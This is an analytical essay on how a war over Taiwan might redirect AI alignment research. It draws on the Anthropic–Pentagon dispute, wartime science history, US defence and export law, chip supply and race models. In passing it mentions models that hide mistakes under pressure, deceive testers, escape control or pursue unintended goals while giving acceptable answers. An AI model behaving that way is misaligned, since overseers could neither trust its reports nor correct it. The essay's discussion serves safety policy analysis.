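| Autonomous weapons | Banned for lethal warfare | Banned where law or policy requires human control | Advisory wording on human oversight |
| Safeguards after delivery | No control by Anthropic | Run and updated by OpenAI | Adjusted at the government's request |

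Pentagon officials said that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation. That stated fear looks odd because Anthropic had no access to its delivered models, while OpenAI kept control of live safeguards. The Pentagon could reply that it trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted its contract term. The dispute would then be mainly about who decides how the military uses AI, and much less about technical risk.

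On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. The Pentagon published almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed "lawful operational use". In July, Warren was still asking for the contracts.

#### How staff responded

Fortune (2026) reported in March that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter urging the companies to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal. When news of Google's negotiations leaked in April, about 600 of its staff signed a letter against an agreement, but the company signed one anyway.

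Google's staff had been more successful in 2018. After protests and several resignations, the company chose not to renew its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2026) compared the two protests and concluded that employees had lost much of their power. The Manhattan Project's scientists had similarly little power by 1945, when dozens of them signed a petition without changing the decision to use the atomic bomb. AI researchers can at least leave for another company, although they have fewer places to go if most large labs have accepted similar terms.

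Google did turn down some military work. In February it quietly left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. Selling access to a finished model takes relatively few researchers, while developing control software for a swarm could occupy a team for years. Google may therefore have greatly increased military use of its AI while keeping most of its researchers on civilian work. The Next Web doubts that the distinction between the two kinds of work means much on classified networks, where outsiders cannot see what the military does with the model. That is a serious objection for anyone worried about harm from the model, but it matters less to what Google's researchers study.

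OpenAI's cleared alignment researchers are the clearest case of safety staff moving toward military work. *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company wanted people who could follow how the military used its models and advise on the risks. These researchers might see failures that no civilian test would reveal. For example, a model that is honest in ordinary use might hide its mistakes when an officer presses it for a quick answer. They could find the fault and help fix it, but they might not be allowed to tell colleagues at other labs. OpenAI has not said how many researchers are involved or what they did before, so it is impossible to say whether this work has taken anyone away from long-term alignment research.

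### Frontier models in the war with Iran

The dispute over Claude overlapped with the American war with Iran in 2026. On 5 March Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the handover, so that troops would not lose important tools during "major combat operations". He said the military was already using it for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations. The armed forces evidently could not replace the model at once, even after the president had denounced the company.

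Little public information exists about how frontier models were used in the war itself. Warren wrote that the Pentagon had expanded its use of AI as part of the war, but complained that it had told Congress almost nothing about how. She asked whether it used AI to select targets and, if so, how it checked the results. As its measure of success, the Pentagon cited the more than 1.3 million employees who had used its AI platform in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts. Most of those prompts could have been for routine paperwork, such as travel forms. The count also began before the war, so it doesn't show how much the war increased use.

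In April the appeals court cited the war when it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A lab that resisted the government during a larger war could expect the courts to defer to the Pentagon at least as much. It might eventually win its case, as Anthropic did in California, but months after it had lost customers or given in.

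The evidence from Iran suggests that the war made the armed forces more dependent on models that companies had already trained, and weakened one company's position when that company tried to limit their use. Nobody has shown that the war moved researchers or computing equipment from alignment to weapons.

### Safety institutes, audits and security

Britain and the United States have also changed the public bodies that test AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to test for national-security risks, including hidden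 access points in foreign models, and presented the change as a turn away from regulation.

Both changes favoured security, but neither ended work on alignment. The British institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research in July 2025, five months after it dropped "safety" from its name. The American centre is a partner in AI Forge, which includes research on alignment. Work on social harms such as bias lost more under the new remits than work on alignment did, because security officials can easily see a model that escapes control as a threat, while a biased hiring tool seems to fall outside their responsibility. Both changes came in peacetime, so they show a shift in political language and priorities rather than an effect of war.

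The White House Accord on Super Intelligence favours safety more directly. Companies signed its voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September 2026. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

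These deadlines require the companies to hire their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. An auditor could check whether a lab tests its models for deception, or only whether it protects the models' code from foreign spies. Both checks are useful, but only the first would support alignment research. Because the commitments are voluntary, they would be easy to suspend in a war if officials thought that audits were delaying a model the armed forces needed.

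One part of the government has accepted Anthropic's promises on safety in the accord, while another part still labels the company a security risk. A wartime government might be just as divided, with some officials asking a lab for more safety testing while others pressed it to remove safeguards.

### A result that two labs kept secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government before the public and are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. The Record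 reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

The companies withheld a dangerous result though no law required it, as physicists did with papers on fission in 1940. Unlike the physicists, they have disclosed that a weakness exists. The disclosure gives banks and governments a reason to replace old systems, but attackers also learn from it that there is something to look for.

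Withholding the methods seems sensible, since publishing them could expose systems that their owners have not yet replaced. It does not obviously harm alignment research, and neither company linked it to a war. The case matters for Taiwan because frontier labs already have a working way to report a dangerous result to the government and keep it from everyone else. In a war, officials could ask them to do the same with findings that matter to alignment, such as a reliable way to make a model ignore its training.

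### Short records and partial mobilisation

All these cases are recent, and the most informative are less than a year old. The lasting effects of OSRD's contracts took years to show, so a count of researchers or papers in 2026 could easily miss a similar change. A doctoral student who chose a defence topic this autumn because of the Iran war might not publish a first paper until 2027 or later.

The sources also vary in quality. Lin's ruling rests on emails and sworn statements and is by far the best evidence here. The terms of Google's contract come from press reports, and OpenAI chose which parts of its own contract to publish. Reporters are also more likely to cover resignations, lawsuits and angry letters than an alignment researcher who quietly spends half the week on a military customer's problem, although much of the redirection might happen this way.

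The countries that mobilised most fully, Ukraine and Israel, are not home to the leading frontier labs. The United States is, but it fought Iran without conscripting engineers, rationing chips or taking over the labs. Its researchers could keep their jobs and research topics, and most seem to have done so. A war over Taiwan would put them under much more pressure to change jobs or topics.

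## How a war over Taiwan would differ from the earlier cases

The National Defense Research Committee started work about eighteen months before the United States entered the Second World War, and the war then lasted more than three and a half years. A war over Taiwan might leave far less time for preparation or research. To invade, China would probably have to gather ships and troops for weeks where satellites could see them, but it could turn a large naval exercise into a blockade within days. Nobody can say with confidence how long the fighting would last.

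The Rad Lab worked quickly, but it still took almost seventeen months before an aircraft attacked a submarine using one of its radar sets. Officials who expected a six-week war would have little reason to start such a project, much as Germany's leaders left most academic scientists at their peacetime work in 1940. A short war is therefore less likely to redirect researchers to military work while it lasts, which gives alignment research some protection.

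The aftermath could be worse. The first Soviet satellite led the United States to found ARPA within months, even though it killed nobody. An American defeat in the Pacific would be far more frightening. If officials then prepared for a second war, the pressure on alignment research could last for years.

The United States is also better prepared to redirect AI research to military work than it was to redirect physics. In 1940 Vannevar Bush had to create an agency and a new kind of contract. Today DARPA already funds AI research, and eight companies have agreements to put their technology on classified networks. Military work could therefore start sooner, which would leave less time to set aside money or computing for alignment.

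### Private companies and private money

Most leading physicists in 1940 worked at universities, whereas a handful of companies now employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model. That makes it easier to start moving researchers to military work, because the government could reach much of the field through a few chief executives, but keeping them there may be harder. A professor on leave could expect to return to his post, but a company that moves its best engineers to a military project for two years may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't.

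This concentration is mostly bad for alignment research. In 1940, no single employer could have stopped American research on the atom. Today, many alignment researchers work for the same managers as the people who build the products, so a decision at one company could reassign a noticeable part of the field.

The balance between government and private money has also reversed. OSRD spent far more on research than universities had before the war, but the Pentagon can't dominate AI spending in that way. It wants $46 billion for AI infrastructure in 2027, while TSMC alone has pledged $165 billion for factories in Arizona, according to bne IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026). Live in the Future reports that TSMC has since raised its pledge to $265 billion.

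A government that cannot outbid private customers is more likely to use its legal powers to redirect AI. A lab with private money can also keep paying for alignment research, whatever the Pentagon wants. But a war that cut off new chips would threaten that money, and alignment research would be an obvious thing to cut because it has no customers.

### Models and AI workers that can change tasks at once

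Radar engineers had to invent most of what the armed forces needed. But a general-purpose model that summarises contracts for a law firm can summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence officer with little or no new research. The armed forces could therefore use far more AI while moving few researchers to military work, as they seem to have done during the war with Iran.

This has mixed effects on alignment. If a lab teaches its main model to admit its mistakes, military users benefit along with everyone else, which gives the work a military justification even though it isn't military work. But officials can't isolate a general model as they could a separate weapons project. If they think that any improvement to the model helps the enemy, they have a reason to make the whole lab secret, including its alignment team.

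AI systems also now do part of the research. Scientists need time to learn a new field, but a lab can give thousands of AI agents a new task in an afternoon by changing their instructions and the data they can access. Human researchers still choose the problems and check the results, but they no longer limit how quickly a lab can redirect its research as they did in the 1940s.

If a lab moved its AI agents from testing models for deception to finding flaws in Chinese software, alignment research could lose a great deal of work, and outsiders might not notice for months because no one would resign or move house. When physicists left for the Rad Lab, by contrast, their universities had to find substitutes and their journals shrank. The change would at least be easy to reverse. A field that loses its doctoral students for five years is short of researchers for much longer, whereas agents could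 return to alignment as soon as a manager gave them the chips.

### From scarce people to scarce chips

OSRD's leaders fought draft boards to keep individual physicists. In a war over Taiwan, labs would probably compete hardest for chips, because human researchers and AI agents both need them.

The United States depends on Taiwan for much more than advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's newest AI platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners there. Nvidia's rival AMD uses Taiwanese companies for its Helios system, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip.

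American chip production is growing slowly. Michigan Public (2025) reported that TSMC's first Arizona factory reached high-volume production in late 2024. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, a target that Taiwan has called "impossible", according to the Stimson Center. Trump has predicted that the United States will have half of the chip manufacturing business by then.

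People who know the industry expect less. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that about 30 per cent of the company's capacity for its newest chips would be in Arizona once the site was complete, but he gave no date (Wccftech, *TSMC Eager to Build an Independent Chip Supply Chain in the US*). *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (Pollard and Brown, 2026) cites an industry association's estimate that the United States could capture at least 28 per cent of the world's advanced capacity. The Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, bne IntelliNews reported. Lien may prefer the factories to stay in Taiwan, but his estimate is the most useful of these for judging a war in the next few years because it has a date.

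After a wafer is finished, another plant has to package it into AI chips by joining processors and memory into one unit, and Taiwan does much of this work as well. Pollard and Brown report that TSMC has only recently begun building an advanced packaging plant in Arizona. Until such plants are running, a blockade could leave American labs short of usable chips even if Arizona's factories kept producing wafers.

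Chips already installed in American data centres would keep working for years after a blockade began, however, so the first effect would be to stop growth in computing. While the supply is growing, a lab can give its alignment team more computing without taking any from another team, but once it is fixed, every chip the armed forces take must come from another user. Scarcity would therefore make redirection more likely, because officials would have to decide who goes without. It would also hurt alignment research directly, although it would slow capabilities research too.

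Some alignment research could continue with very little compute. A student with a few old chips can study deception in a small open model, but could not test how a new frontier model behaves over a week of unsupervised work, which is closer to what alignment researchers worry about.

China might be less exposed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on domestic companies using foreign factories, including TSMC's, for advanced chips. Such a ban would weaken Chinese AI in peacetime but reduce the damage a war would do to it. If American officials saw their lead shrinking because of the blockade, they would have another reason to put all available chips into capabilities.

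### What American law allows

#### The Defense Production Act

The most useful law for directing chips is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act.

One lets an official attach a priority rating to a contract, which requires the supplier to fill that order before its others. Agencies do this regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established. In a war, the Pentagon might place a rated order for a third of a cloud company's AI chips. A charity that rented some of those chips for safety experiments would then have to wait, even if the order did not mention alignment. A rating would bind TSMC's factories in Arizona but not those in Taiwan.

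The other power goes further, letting the president make companies accept contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War but has barely used it since. To control a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military could not otherwise get enough without serious disruption. AI chips would easily meet that test if Taiwan's factories stopped.

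Courts have not decided how far either power applies to AI labs. When the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February, it might have been demanding the same model without the contract's limits, or a model retrained to have fewer safeguards. Rozenshtein thinks the first demand is contestable, though the act's broad wording on allocation somewhat favours the government. The second looks more like an order for a new product, and companies can normally refuse orders for things they do not supply. It would also raise an unsettled free speech question, because a lab's training choices might count as expression.

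An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, and the government still hasn't done so. Lawfare reported that within days the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the act against Anthropic.

Forced retraining would be especially damaging to alignment research, because the people who best know how to remove a model's safeguards are often the ones who put them in. An order to remove them would therefore take up the safety team's time first. Rozenshtein points out that the government may not need to win a court case over such an order, since a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behavior.

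One weakness of the act is that most of it keeps expiring. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the latest expiry date to 11 December 2026, as part of a stopgap funding bill that became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all of the Gulf War's fighting, and again for part of autumn 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress also let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953.

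A pending bill would renew the act for five years and let presidents use the priority power only in a declared emergency or disaster. A House committee approved it 41 to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The new limit would restrain a president much more in a contract dispute like Anthropic's than in a war, when declaring an emergency would be easy.

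#### The Invention Secrecy Act

The system of patent secrecy orders used in the Second World War became permanent in 1951. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes how it works. Patent office staff compare each application with a secret list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence agency. If the agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues an order that binds the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention, with penalties that include prison. In peacetime the government has to renew each order every year, but an order made during a war can last until a year after the fighting ends.

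The patent office imposed 356 new secrecy orders in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 45 in 2020, and had 6,471 in effect, according to its figures in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. None of the new orders in 2024 applied to private inventors with no government connection, although an average of 15 a year had done so since 2020.

The act would probably do little to redirect AI research, because it applies to patent applications, and labs can keep their methods as trade secrets instead. It also works badly once an inventor has published an invention. Nestor argues that a 2013 change to patent law made this problem worse by giving inventors more freedom to disclose an invention before they file.

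Nestor also thinks the orders may be unconstitutional, since they block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts have rarely considered the argument. An inventor under an order has trouble getting a case heard, and may lose the right to bring one when the government lifts the order.

#### Export controls

Export controls are the most adaptable of these powers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies, wherever those centres are. It also requires licences to send such chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American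 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. These controls direct chips away from a rival but do not assign them to the American military, so they do little to redirect American research.

The effect of export controls on models is less settled. In January 2025 the US government adopted a control on exporting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but it began to withdraw the rule that May. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, argues that courts treat code as protected speech and would examine any ban on publishing it very strictly. This is too confident, because in 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that software was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

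The government has since tried a more direct method. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports a June 2026 enforcement action involving Anthropic. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, describes an order that halted access to Claude Fable 5, a model already in wide use, and calls it the first of its kind. The order relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. TIMEWELL's account is second-hand, but if it is right, officials can cut off access to a model without first publishing a rule.

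Another open problem is who counts as the exporter when a model outputs controlled information at a user's request. Just Security calls this one of the most fundamental questions in applying the controls to AI. If the lab were the exporter, it would have a strong reason to restrict outside access to its models in a war, and independent alignment researchers would be among those who lost access.

The government has more power over chips than over the AI researchers who use them. None of these laws lets an official order a researcher to change topic. Officials also could not use the draft to pressure researchers, as they could in the 1940s, because the United States has not drafted anyone since 1973.

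### Researchers born abroad

Britain kept refugee scientists from enemy countries out of its radar research at the start of the Second World War. Otto Frisch, from Austria, and Rudolf Peierls, from Germany, could not join their colleagues at the University of Birmingham who were building the cavity magnetron, a device for radar. This left them time to think about fission, which seemed too remote from practical use to need much secrecy. In March 1940 they calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, might be enough for a bomb. The figure was far too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a weapon. Their memorandum led Britain to set up a committee on the bomb, which at first excluded both of them.

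A war with China would affect a much larger part of AI research. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 took their first degrees in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. An American security clearance normally requires citizenship, and many naturalised citizens with family in China would probably wait a long time for clearance. This makes these researchers less likely to be redirected to military work, and makes redirection harder for the country as a whole.

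Excluding researchers without clearances from classified projects could help alignment, as a similar exclusion helped fission. If American-born engineers left for those projects and alignment stayed open, the excluded researchers might move into it. But it is at least as plausible that alignment would lose researchers. Much alignment research needs close access to a frontier model, and the deemed-export rule could deny that access to Chinese citizens who are not permanent residents. Some would go home, and others might choose a field that did not vet their family ties.

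Officials would have some reason to be suspicious. Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos spy, was a German refugee whom Britain interned in 1940, then released and hired for its bomb project. But if the Allies had excluded every refugee, they would also have lost Frisch and Peierls. Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was formally an enemy alien for most of 1942.

### How China directs civilian AI research

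China would enter a war with closer links between civilian and military research than the United States had in 1940. "Military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology, people and facilities between the two sectors, became a national strategy under Xi in 2015. In 2017 Xi took charge of a new commission to oversee it, and that year's national AI plan applied it to AI. A 2010 law also lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation.

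China's military still gets much of its everyday AI work done through contracts. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) studied nearly 350 AI contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. This is closer to OSRD's method than to a state simply commanding its engineers. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Kania and Laskai, 2021) argues that American officials often mistake the strategy's ambitions for its results.

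China would probably redirect civilian AI research to military goals quickly, since the state has the contacts and the legal power to do so. The change might also be smaller than in the United States, because China has already redirected some of this research.

China also has alignment researchers, whom American discussions of the AI race often leave out. A team based largely at Peking University wrote *AI Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2023), one of the field's most detailed surveys. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, and the Chinese government's AI safety framework lists loss of human control as a danger. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 that safety measures are important, and they planned talks on AI for September. A war would very likely end such talks.

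It is hard to tell from published papers how much money or computing this work receives, or whether China's leading companies use its results. The Communist Party's desire for control might protect part of it, since an official who fears what a chatbot might write about Tiananmen Square has a good reason to fund methods for steering models. These methods could also help with alignment, but they would mostly be judged by what a model writes, and a model can write acceptable answers while pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

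### Taiwan's own technology industry

Taiwan has the strongest reason to turn its engineers to defence, and it has begun to do so. Campbell (2026), in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*, describes Taiwan's bet that drone swarms as well as advanced chips can deter Beijing, and the political and commercial obstacles to it. Since 2024, the defence ministry has set up an innovation office and an AI office. The AI office is trying to speed up purchases of tools for tasks such as image recognition and cyber defence.

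Taiwan's armed forces are still at an early stage with AI, according to *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026). Chao and Bresnick found nearly 50 articles on AI published since 2023 by Taiwan's military journals and the defence ministry's think tank, compared with nearly 90 on unmanned systems. The AI articles identified six barriers, from weak digital infrastructure to a lack of talent. One is that the military has no common technical standards for AI, so the services could end up building incompatible systems. Taiwan's two main parties also disagree about defence spending.

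The ministry plans a committee to classify AI risks and verify systems during development, which would be assurance research and a useful start. Taiwan has none of the leading frontier labs, so moving its engineers to military work would probably take little directly from alignment research. The indirect effect could be much larger, because Taiwan has conscription, and losing chip engineers to the infantry or drone workshops would reduce the world's supply of AI chips even if no missile hit a factory.

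### Missing failures and short wars

The main historical cases are American successes, but Japan gained less from its wartime science. Its engineers had built their own cavity magnetrons by 1939, but its army and navy competed for scientists and shared little, and Japan never made comparable use of the device. Its physicists also worked on an atomic bomb that came nowhere near completion, and they lost years of other research just as their American colleagues did. Leaving out such failures exaggerates what governments gain by redirecting science, though not necessarily what science loses.

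A war over Taiwan could also be short, and histories of wartime science seldom cover short wars because few scientists change fields during them. The fighting in the Gulf War of 1991 lasted about six weeks, and probably very few scientists changed fields because of it. The AI that helped to plan the movement of supplies came out of research that DARPA was already funding.

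## Forecasts and a worked model of AI research during a Taiwan war

Everything published about how a Taiwan war would affect AI safety is informed speculation. Most of it is forum posts by people who admit they are guessing, and the few numerical estimates rest mainly on judgement. The arguments are still worth following because they differ on specific questions: how long the chips would take to replace, who would be ahead afterwards, and whether anyone would use a delay to make AI safer.

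### Would a war buy time?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects a war to slow AI, but to leave little room for safety research if leaders come to see AI as a matter of national security. In that case, it also predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, assassinations and secret crash projects. It doesn't explain why safety research would be neglected, but secrecy and haste could both be causes. A government that expects the first side with a powerful AI system to win the war will not want to wait for research that might delay its own system. The prediction about safety research seems right for work on future models, but it is too sweeping for work on faults that stop a system from working, which the Manhattan Project paid for.

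The post cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 20-month delay is believable because Nvidia would have to bid for space in Samsung's factories, adapt its designs to Samsung's methods and fix early manufacturing faults before new chips arrived in large numbers. If alignment researchers kept working during the slowdown, they would have longer to prepare for more capable systems.

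The small play-money prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is about whether the loss of chips would outweigh the boost from military research. Traders put the chance that a war would bring advanced AI sooner at 18 per cent. One commenter argued that the war would probably be too short for military research to make up for the chip shortage. Very few people have traded in this market, with no real money at stake, so the figure is little more than an informal poll.

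#### Pooled chips and lost leads

A state crash programme could offset some of the delay at first. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post with a short computer simulation, assumes that the American government would respond to an invasion by giving one company its rivals' computing power, leaving the leading project with 2.5 times as much as before. The post projects that the company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year in peacetime, close to the 3.3-fold yearly growth in total AI computing reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, pooling would immediately give the leading project about nine months of normal growth, and the shortage of new chips would hold it back only later. A war could therefore speed up the most dangerous project for most of a year while slowing the rest of the field.

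The companies in the simulation come from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025. In one of the scenario's endings, the American company has a big enough lead to slow down and build a safer system. The simulation tests whether that lead would survive an invasion. It starts the American company with about nine times the computing power of its Chinese rival, then cuts the American supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. In one version, progress depends on the square root of computing power, because better ideas matter as well as more chips. If China also steals an important model, an invasion in March 2026 leaves the Americans three months ahead, and one in November 2026 leaves them eight months ahead. In the other version, AI systems do the research and progress is proportional to computing power, and an invasion in March leaves the Americans with no lead.

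Both dates have passed without a war. More importantly, much of the conclusion is built into the code. The post says that an invasion would force both countries to rely on their own factories, but the code cuts only the American supply, while the Chinese company's supply keeps growing about fivefold a year, as before. In the code, stealing one model also lets the thief catch up with all of the Americans' progress. According to the post, the Americans would probably stay ahead in the square-root version without the theft.

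Sources disagree about whether China would gain on the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West relies so heavily on Taiwanese chips. *Taiwan war timelines* is less sure, because China also uses chips made in Taiwan, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. The post also warns that China might blockade Taiwan and offer to lift the blockade in return for access to advanced chips from the island's factories. American leaders who didn't think AI was very important might accept that settlement.

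The lead matters because a country that is well ahead can stop to fix a dangerous model without being overtaken. One commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post about a Taiwan war that merges with the wars in Ukraine and Iran, feared that neither side would be far enough ahead to pause if its AI turned out to be misaligned. Another replied that the collapse of trade, cyberattacks and damage to power grids could set both sides back a long way. Both could be right, since the war might delay the first very dangerous system by several years and still leave two governments too evenly matched to be careful in the last few months before it is built.

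Rebuilding could make the race closer after the war than it was before, if new factories opened in several countries and China ended up with a larger share of the world's advanced chips. The delay would help alignment most if researchers had finished something useful before that race began.

### Where the 1.5 percentage points come from

McGuire and Ottinger estimate that an invasion would add about 1.5 percentage points of catastrophic risk, 0.9 from nuclear war and 0.6 from AI and biological risks. This is the best-known numerical estimate of the danger. McGuire, who did the analysis in about 40 hours, has a strong record in forecasting competitions but claims no expertise on Taiwan.

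The nuclear estimate uses a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 62 per cent chance of the United States intervening. McGuire then guessed a 5 per cent chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Multiplying these gives 3.1 per cent, so the final figure of 0.9 per cent must also include the chance that China invades at all, at about 30 per cent.

The other part starts with a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe from AI or biology, 7 points of it from AI. These figures average the estimates of subject experts and successful general forecasters in an earlier study. For AI, the experts had estimated 12 per cent and the forecasters 2 per cent. McGuire then made up four numbers to show how the reasoning works. People could prevent 40 per cent of the risk. Three-quarters of that would take international coordination, and 65 per cent of the coordination would depend on the United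 States and China. An invasion would reduce the prospects for their cooperation by a third. The 10 points become four, then three, then about two, and a third of that is roughly 0.6 points.

The two parts can't quite be added together, because the nuclear figure already allows for the chance that no invasion happens, while the figure for AI and biology assumes that one does. The same inputs would give a total of about 3.7 points if both parts assumed an invasion, or about 1.1 if both allowed for the chance that none happens.

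The 0.6 estimate counts only what the world would lose if two governments stopped cooperating, so it is almost no help in judging whether alignment research would shrink. McGuire says that a war would create strong incentives to rush AI, but the estimate leaves this out, along with the chip supply and any change in what researchers work on. Readers objected that the chip supply could matter more than everything the estimate includes. McGuire and Ottinger do mention chips in a footnote, which says that the harder Taiwan fought, the less likely China would be to capture working factories, and that the West might gain time to develop AI safely. They call this a "repugnant silver lining".

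### What race models assume about safety

Race models address the narrower question of how much safety competitors would give up to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

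A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is *se*ε/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). At this equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

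A war would presumably raise enmity. With two teams and μ set at 1, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 changes the chance of disaster as follows, according to the paper's formulas:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or μ for real governments. But the model does suggest that a wartime merger of laboratories could make the race safer. When teams know nothing about capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so merging four teams into two would exactly cancel a doubling of enmity. Pooling chips, which makes the leading project faster, might therefore also leave it with fewer rivals.

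The other effect is that teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Wartime secrecy could therefore reduce that danger, even while it stopped alignment researchers from reading each other's work. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

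The model's assumptions about safety limit its use for studying alignment research. Each team chooses its safety precautions, and the same precautions always slow it by the same amount. No team can discover a way to be safe with less delay, or learn one from a rival. Alignment research is largely a search for such methods, so the model can represent laboratories using fewer of the precautions they already know, but not a decline in the research itself. If a war did slow that research, precautions would keep causing the same delays for longer, and each laboratory would have more to gain by skipping them.

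Some people doubt that safety measures slow AI development much. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion in which Armstrong took part, one commenter objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would have a negligible effect on the race, "so small that even the sign is uncertain". In the model this corresponds to a high μ, where skill decides the winner and cutting corners gains little. Complete safety is then the best choice for every team when nobody knows anyone's capability. That is a good argument against panicking about the race, but officials act on what they believe, and a general who wrongly thought that safety tests were delaying work by six months might still cancel them.

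### Alignment's present share of AI research

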